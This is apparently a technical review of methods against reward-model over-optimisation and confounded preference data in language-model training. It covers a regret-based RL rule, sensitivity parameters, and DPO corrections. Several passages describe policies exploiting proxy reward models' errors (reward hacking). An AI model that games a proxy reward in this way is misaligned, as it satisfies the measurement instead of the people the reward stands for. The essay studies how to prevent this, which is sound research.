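| Ensembles, BSPO and InfoRM | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.21 |
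| Value rule | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The regret rule ranked first and the value rule last both times. The proxy score kept climbing while PPO's and GRPO's held-out scores peaked and fell. The regret rule's held-out score fell later and more gently. In the earlier version, the regret rule's policy reached a KL divergence of 36 from the reference, compared with 45 for GRPO and 17 for the value rule, so it did not win by staying close to the reference.

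The benefit of the regret rule depends on the proxy. Without the extra fine-tuning, the proxy agreed with the evaluator on only 73.6% of pairs. Over-optimisation was then more severe, and the methods' curves separated more sharply. With a 435-million-parameter proxy that agreed on 95.2% of pairs, most of the curves lay close together. Wang and colleagues see the clearest benefit in the middle case, where the proxy is informative but still makes exploitable errors.

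### Which ingredients mattered

Wang and colleagues also compared a fixed radius with a growing one, and a smooth bonus with a hard one that gives the whole $\tilde\delta$ to a single sampled answer. The growing radius helped more than the smooth bonus, which added a further gain. The fixed radius with a hard bonus did worst, even though it is the most direct translation of the theorem. In the earlier version it peaked at 1.29, below plain GRPO at 1.35.

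The fixed radius of 40 partly explains this. A hard bonus of 40 is much larger than ordinary differences in reward, so after normalisation the chosen answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and the other fifteen all have about −0.26. The differences among those fifteen then have little effect on the update.

It is less clear that the radius needs to *grow*. The search over fixed radii stopped at 40. For the growing radius, the reported setting was $\alpha=10$, the largest value in the search. If the KL divergence covers whole answers, as the earlier version describes, the growing radius passes 40 once the divergence reaches 4 and could later exceed 300. A larger fixed radius with a smooth bonus might have done as well and would have been a useful comparison.

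### How convincing is the comparison?

The lead over GRPO is a modest 0.16 on the evaluator's scale. If differences on that scale behave like Bradley–Terry rewards, the evaluator would prefer the regret-trained model's answer to GRPO's roughly 54% of the time.

Surprisingly, all four published remedies peaked below GRPO, which has no remedy. This may be partly because they aim to prevent a late decline, and the ensembles' curves were flatter. But the remedies also look weaker than they could have been. The ensemble members were much smaller than the main proxy, and InfoRM only added a small penalty to the ordinary proxy score instead of replacing it. Wang and colleagues tried at least 25 settings of the regret rule with a growing radius, but list only one setting for each remedy.

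The disagreement penalty may also have been the wrong size. Hahami and colleagues derive its multiplier from the KL penalty instead of tuning it. Under their formula, the multiplier of 1 used here corresponds to $\beta=0.5$, but these runs had no KL penalty. At $\beta=0$, the formula reduces to using the lowest score in the ensemble. Wang and colleagues also implemented that rule but left it out of the main comparison.

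The gap of 0.64 between the regret rule and the value rule has a similar problem. According to the appendix, the value rule's runs used a fixed radius, so some of the gap may come from the regret rule's growing radius rather than the switch to regret. The earlier version is better evidence for regret because both rules used the same schedule and the gap was even larger.

I would put more weight on these numbers if people had judged the answers.

 

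The evaluator that gives the final score is another reward model. It also labelled the proxy's training pairs, and Wang and colleagues used it to tune the regret rule. A developer with a trusted evaluator like this could stop training when its score peaks, or train on the evaluator directly.

The evaluator is also not a very accurate stand-in for people. According to its documentation page, Hugging Face's *Reward model based deberta-v3-large-tasksource-nli*, it picks the answer that people preferred in 75.2% of HH-RLHF validation pairs. The model that served as the strong proxy does so in 69.3%. This 5.9-point gap exceeds the 4.8 points possible on pairs where the two models agree 95.2% of the time, so the agreement figures must come from a different and probably easier mix of pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a trained model with held-out human judgements,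 adversarial prompts and safety tests, none of which this benchmark includes.

### Replications and related methods

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, a run on a larger policy or an account of a developer using the method. The only direct evidence therefore comes from a policy of half a billion parameters writing short answers.

The closest later work, *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), deals with training data from several known sources, such as different tasks or groups of annotators. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the loss on each source and adds an allowance for uncertainty, which grows while a source goes unsampled. It trains on the source with the highest total. The paper tests the method in supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. In preference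 optimisation, the worst source changed about 31 times per 1,000 steps, so a fixed choice would soon have been out of date.

Despite the title, the goal is closer to the value rule. Zang and colleagues look for the model with the lowest loss on its worst source, and "regret" measures how far training falls short of that model along the way. For $K$ sources and $T$ steps, they prove that the total shortfall grows roughly as $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, so the average per step shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. In their experiments, the method improved performance on the worst source with almost no overhead. It could help with the jargon example if the developer had recorded which labels came from novices, but not if the log is anonymous.

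Research outside language models gives some support for minimising regret. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* shows, in theory and in experiments, that methods aimed at regret can outperform those aimed at worst-case loss in regression problems with many variables.

### A test with a confounder

Wang and colleagues did not introduce or measure a confounder, and their setup could hide one. The evaluator learned from HH-RLHF, where the annotators' objective depended on the type of prompt, and the proxy learned from the evaluator. If the evaluator learned an error from that confounding, the proxy probably shares it, and a policy that exploits the error would score well on both.

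A direct test would use simulated judges whose true rewards are known. Half the population could be experts and half novices, with experts judging most of the technical prompts, as in the jargon example. One proxy would be trained on this log without the judges' identities. A second would be trained on labels from randomly assigned judges, with enough label noise or few enough labels to make it agree with the population's average reward as often as the first does. The two proxies would then differ only in whether their errors follow the confounder.

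The experimenters would train policies against each proxy with the regret rule, the value rule, and GRPO with and without a KL penalty. They must choose all the settings using only data a real developer would have, which excludes the true rewards. They would then compare the policies' average true reward across the whole population, and separately on the prompts where confounding had reversed the order of the answers. Repeating the test with four times as many preference comparisons would show whether any benefit remains when sampling error is smaller.

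The theory suggests that the regret rule will do less well against the confounded proxy than against the noisy one. The exact rule behind the algorithm can't reverse the proxy's ranking, so where that ranking is wrong, the rule can only limit the harm. If the rule still beat GRPO by as much on the confounded proxy as on the noisy one, that would be the first experimental evidence that it helps with confounding.

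## How large the uncertainty set should be, and which data would shrink it

An experimenter running a simulation knows how strong the confounder is, but a developer with real preference data can't determine it from the log. In the earlier example, half of all users judged answers A and B, and 60% of them preferred A. If 60% of the other half would also prefer A, the sensitivity parameter $\Lambda$, which caps hidden confounding, can be 1. If only 30% would, $\Lambda$ must be at least 2. Both cases produce the same log, so even a million more labels from the same half of users would not distinguish them.

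*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limit in medicine, where estimating the true strength of confounding is infeasible without further assumptions. The radius of an uncertainty set around a learned reward has the same problem, because we can estimate from the log only the part of the radius needed to cover sampling error.

### Too small or too large

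If the set leaves out the true reward, the regret bounds no longer apply, and nothing in the training run reveals it. A very large set keeps the guarantee but makes it nearly worthless. For the rule that minimises worst-case regret, Wang and colleagues give the policy exactly once the radius $\delta$ exceeds the sum of the gaps between each score and the lowest score:

$$\pi_i=\frac1n+\frac{\hat r_i-\text{mean score}}{\delta}.$$

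With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, this formula applies when the radius $\delta$ is at least 1.4. Beyond that point, doubling $\delta$ halves the gap between each answer's probability and 1/3, and at $\delta=14$ the probabilities are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Methods that measure improvement over a baseline instead return to that baseline as the radius grows.

In a simulation by Jin and colleagues, the true $\Lambda$ was known to be about 4.5, and a policy that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. The policy with the best worst-case improvement achieved its highest actual welfare when the assumed $\Lambda$ was only about 2.7, and became too cautious at higher values. This happened because the method optimises for the most damaging hidden factor that the assumed $\Lambda$ permits, and the simulated factor was milder.

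### Ways to choose the number

The most direct way to choose $\Lambda$ is to estimate how over- or under-represented each kind of user is among the judges, because $\Lambda$ depends on this when only a small fraction of users judge any one prompt. If novices are half of all users but write 30% of technical prompts, $\Lambda$ must be at least $0.5/0.3\approx1.7$. If they write 20%, it must be at least 2.5, and if they write 10%, at least 5. A developer who roughly knows the users can defend such an estimate, although it covers only the hidden factors that somebody thought of.

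Another way is to hide a recorded characteristic and measure how strong a confounder it would have been. Suppose programmers are 40% of users and 60% of the judges of a coding prompt. If occupation were not recorded, it would be a hidden confounder with $\Lambda=1.5$. When few users judge the pair, $\Lambda=1.25$ can be enough to overturn a 60% majority, so an unrecorded factor as strong as occupation could overturn it too. Jin and colleagues similarly leave out each covariate in turn and check how much the estimated odds of treatment change.

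Statisticians call this benchmarking, and many papers warn about it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) explains that benchmarking $\Lambda$ requires assuming that the hidden factor causes the same worst-case error as the recorded one, and that benchmarking can't rule out hidden confounders. According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), the benchmarks don't bound the real confounder unless hidden and recorded factors are roughly interchangeable. Informal benchmarking can understate the bias even when the researcher is right about the relative strength of the two factors, as an example in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) shows.

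Sizing the uncertainty set is difficult partly because researchers must choose how to measure hidden confounding. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) points out that the meaning of a relative measure depends on which covariates are used for comparison, and its method lets researchers exclude some of them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) argues that such a measure should equal about 1 if chance alone had decided which factors were recorded. Some measures are centred on other values because they treat hidden and recorded factors differently. In preference data, the recorded factors are often demographic. In PRISM, these were only loosely linked to prompt topics, so using them as a benchmark could lead researchers to underestimate confounding by expertise.

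Instead of choosing $\Lambda$ in advance, a developer can report the value at which the decision changes. In the jargon example, where 73% of logged judges preferred the jargon-heavy answer, the majority first fails at $\Lambda=0.5/0.27\approx1.85$. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) compares a critical value of this kind with benchmarks from recorded covariates. If no single covariate is a natural comparison, it averages the benchmarks over all groups of covariates of a given size and finds the largest size at which the conclusion still holds. Someone still has to decide whether 1.85 is plausible before choosing a policy.

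Randomised data can help with that decision. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compare an observational study with a trial of the same treatment and find the smallest $\Lambda$ at which the trial's result is statistically compatible with the observational bounds. This gives a lower bound on the true confounding, and they flag the study as too confounded if the bound exceeds the critical value. For hormone therapy and coronary heart disease, the lower bound was 1.224 and the critical value 1.164, so they flagged the study. Among women who had not used the therapy before, the lower bound was 1.009 and the critical value 1.017, so they did not.

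The bound can be far too low. In the jargon example, even unlimited labels from randomly assigned judges would give a lower bound of 2.04, although the true $\Lambda$ is 5. The method detects only the bias that a hidden factor causes and misses biases that cancel out on average.

Jin and colleagues used randomisation differently in their job-training study. Eligibility was random, which gave them a separate set of bounds. They chose the smallest $\Lambda$ at which their own lower bound was at least as cautious as the one from randomisation for 80% of applicants. This gave 2.5 for worst-case improvement and 4.5 for worst-case value. The two values differ even though the applicants and their hidden motives were the same, so neither is an estimate of how strong the confounding was. They advise reporting results over a range of $\Lambda$ values.

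Wang and colleagues suggest using a pilot to estimate the radius around a reward model. The developer samples answers from the initial policy, scores them with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and uses the total difference per prompt as a first guess. The two models' scores must have a common zero and scale. The pilot covers only answers from the initial policy, which is one reason to let the radius grow with KL divergence during training. Its main weakness is that the estimated radius would be too small if the stronger model had the same confounding as the proxy. In the jargon example, labels from randomly assigned people would reveal the error of about 1.2 in the reward gap.

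### Does the number need a meaning?

Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, describe a disagreement among statisticians and economists over whether sensitivity parameters should be interpretable. Masten and Poirier, following Rosenbaum, hold that a parameter does not always need an interpretation. The analysis shows how far the starting assumptions can fail, for whatever reason, before the conclusion changes. Heckman argued in 2000 that such work would have more influence if its parameters had an economic meaning, and Cinelli and Hazlett also favour interpretable ones.

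Jun and Zincenko take the second side. A researcher who doesn't know what a deviation represents can't judge how likely it is or how much weight to give the resulting range. They find caps on odds ratios not transparent enough, so they use the number of hidden types of people instead. With assumptions about how outcomes vary within each type, the data can narrow this number, and in a well-known job-training dataset they narrow it to two, three or four. If there are two types, the average effect is either 0.28 or 0.56. If there are three or four, the range is as wide as the method allows.

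Their approach won't transfer to anonymous choices between two answers, because any mixture of types produces a single preference share. But their argument for interpretation seems right for preference training, because a developer has to pick a number and train on it, whereas a researcher can publish a critical value and leave readers to judge it. Colleagues can check the claim that novices write at least a fifth of these prompts, but they can't check a chi-squared radius of 0.1.

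### Prompts assigned at random

Randomly assigning prompts to annotators gives the most useful data for reducing uncertainty from hidden confounding. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar contrast this with letting people write the prompts they judge. With random assignment, the recorded share of annotators who prefer one response estimates the share in the population they came from.

A small sample goes a long way if the developer wants only one number, such as a new policy's win rate against the old one. At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires at most

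$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx385$$

independent comparisons. Each can use a different prompt, provided that chance selects the prompts and the judges from the populations of interest. In the jargon example, 385 judgements of the technical pair would narrow the share to roughly 40% to 50%, whereas sensitivity analysis at $\Lambda=5$ left it between 15% and 95%. Precision becomes expensive quickly, since a margin of 1 point needs about 9,600 comparisons and separate estimates for 20 topics need 20 samples.

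*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which one vendor supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and another supplied those for multilingual prompts. The first vendor's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while the second's more often gave hedged judgements. The vendors may have trained people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. We can't tell from the labels which explanation is right, because the vendor changes with the type of prompt. Assigning prompts to vendors at random would settle this, as would sending a few hundred of the same prompts to both.

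Random assignment lowers label quality. The dataset's creators required a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience for coding ones, presumably because a randomly chosen user may prefer a confident but wrong proof. Random assignment measures what users prefer, which is a poor target when an answer can be incorrect. It also doesn't remove disagreement among users, so a policy trained on the average preference may still serve some groups badly.

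### Two labels from the same person

Annotator identifiers let the developer detect persistent disagreement. To estimate how common each kind of person is among users, the developer also needs some record of the user population.

Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO uses pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person. A random code shared by the two rows of the log is enough to link them, so nobody has to record who the person is or what type they belong to. This should also make the data less intrusive to collect.

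The correction starts from the error that DPO makes when people differ. Let $\Delta_u$ be type $u$'s reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $\bar\Delta$ be its average over types. The share of people who choose $y_1$ is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$, but DPO treats it as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Expand the logistic function around the average gap:

$$\sigma(\Delta_u)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\sigma'(\bar\Delta)(\Delta_u-\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\sigma''(\bar\Delta)(\Delta_u-\bar\Delta)^2.$$

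Averaging over types removes the middle term, because the deviations average zero. Writing $V$ for the variance of the gaps leaves

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

For a positive gap, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the share towards 50%. DPO mistakes this for a small reward gap.

The next step is to estimate $V$, which anonymous labels can't reveal. Let $J_1$ be the chance that the same person, asked twice, picks $y_1$ both times, and $J_2$ the chance that they pick $y_1$ and then $y_2$. Then $J_1$ is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)^2$, and $J_1+J_2$ is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$. The difference $J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$ is therefore the variance, across types, of the probability of choosing $y_1$. Near the average, a small change in the gap changes that probability by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)$ times as much, so

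$$V\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

Finally, replace the unknown $\bar\Delta$ with the policy's implicit reward gap, $m=h_\pi(y_1)-h_\pi(y_2)$. The corrected loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded choice, where the probability of choosing $y_1$ is now

$$\sigma(m)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary DPO, and the derivation suggests $\alpha=1$.

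Suppose half of all people favour A by 2 and the other half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. A wins 69% of comparisons, so DPO estimates a gap of 0.80. If each person compares A and B twice, 51.3% pick A both times and 17.7% pick A then B. The corrected loss uses these figures to estimate a gap of 1.01.

The correction does much worse when a few people feel very strongly. In the earlier population, where 90% favoured A by 0.69 and 10% favoured B by 10, B is better by 0.38 on average. DPO puts A ahead by 0.41, and the correction, starting from the reference policy, raises this to about 0.49. The formula estimates the variance of the gaps at 0.7 when it is about 10, because somebody with a gap of 10 chooses almost the same way as somebody with a gap of 5. Two labels per person therefore help with moderate disagreement, but they can't replace a limit on how strong preferences may be.

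Developers would rarely ask someone the same question twice, so Shirali and colleagues train a model of $J$ on two different comparisons by the same person, then use it to predict the result of repeating one. A passing mood that affects both labels would look like a lasting difference between people. Their test used 40 prompts, 40 possible answers and three types. DPO favoured compromise answers, while the corrected loss favoured those with the highest average reward, and did so more strongly as $\alpha$ rose above 1. They did not test the correction on a language model.

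### Feedback from every type

A developer who knows the types and has a label from each type on every pair may not need approximations. Shirali and colleagues show that a direct loss can then be consistent, meaning that it finds the policy with the best average reward as data accumulate, but their loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

They also prove that this waste is unavoidable when there are more than three equally common types, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through the trained and reference policies. Under these conditions, any consistent loss must discard every comparison that produces a disagreement. The odds of a unanimous verdict for one answer rather than the other depend on the sum of the types' gaps, but the odds of a split verdict against the same verdict with every vote reversed depend on some gaps minus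 others.

Discarding pairs on which annotator types disagree leaves few usable comparisons when there are many types. If each of four types prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.7, about 25% of pairs produce a unanimous verdict. With ten such types, only 2.8% do, so each usable comparison takes roughly 350 labels. The experiment that reported a gain of about four points in agreement with the true average avoided this loss by drawing new labels from simulated annotators until all three types agreed, which isn't possible with real annotators.

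Shirali and colleagues suggest an indirect method that keeps all the data. The developer fits a separate reward model for each type, averages the models' scores, relabels the comparisons using the average and runs DPO on them. This method is consistent if the individual reward models are, but each additional type requires training and storing another reward model.

### Ratings against a fixed standard

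*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, from May 2026, fixes the zero and the unit of reward with two yes-or-no ratings of each answer, called anchors. People might say whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is good. If the value of an answer varies normally between people, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the share who place it above threshold $\tau_k$ is

$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

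With $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, these are two linear equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

If the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1, an answer that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If only 69% find another answer acceptable but 50% still find it good, its mean is also about 1, but its standard deviation is about 2. The model trains on both the comparisons and the anchors, with a weight that sets how much the anchors count.

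The method depends on everyone using the same standard, since it cannot distinguish a lenient rater from someone who values the answer more. A normal distribution also fits badly if a small minority has extreme views, and anchors collected mostly from experts mainly reflect experts' preferences. The paper reports better reward models and policies on four datasets, but it derived its anchors from the scores of other reward models and AI judges, cut at fixed quantiles, so it did not test whether people can provide consistent anchors.

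### Several judgements of one comparison

Asking several people about the same pair provides an estimate of the preference share that methods such as DPO-PRO need. With only ten judgements of an evenly divided pair, that estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

For a fixed labelling budget, collecting more pairs may help more than collecting more judgements on each pair. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict preference shares from 50,000 labels, either ten on each of 5,000 prompts or one on each of 50,000. The single labels gave a lower squared error on both models they tried, 0.076 against 0.097 on one of them. However, they used reinforcement learning for the single labels and supervised training for the repeated ones, so the difference may not be due to the labels alone. All the labels also came from an AI model playing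 random personas. Still, the result suggests collecting repeated judgements only on a subset of pairs where the developer wants to measure disagreement.

HelpSteer3 has several human judgements for each pair of answers, each with a strength from "slightly better" to "much better". Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to test whether strong judgements are easier to reproduce. They hid one annotator's vote at a time, kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all favoured the same answer, and checked whether the hidden vote agreed. They grouped these cases by the average strength of the visible votes on a scale from 1 to 3.

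| Average strength of visible votes | Hidden votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The strongest and weakest groups differ by 3.65 points (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32), and a larger part of the dataset gave a similar result. Khorasani and colleagues say the audit does not establish that the steps between strengths are equal or that strength measures confidence. It also can't distinguish a large difference in reward from an ordinary difference judged with little noise, and it applies only where the other annotators already agree.

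A simpler explanation for the perfect scores is that the dataset's creators filtered the judgements before release. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. The scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, so one annotator can contradict the other two only if all three said "slightly better", which puts every split decision in the weakest group. The counts fit this exactly. With three votes per pair, 7,165 hidden votes from 2,467 pairs imply 118 split decisions, and 118 is 3.65% of 3,236.

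The filter is sensible because large disagreements can mean that an annotator missed something. But it also removes the disagreement that a developer would need to measure to choose an uncertainty set. The useful data for that choice are the original three to five votes, including any outliers.
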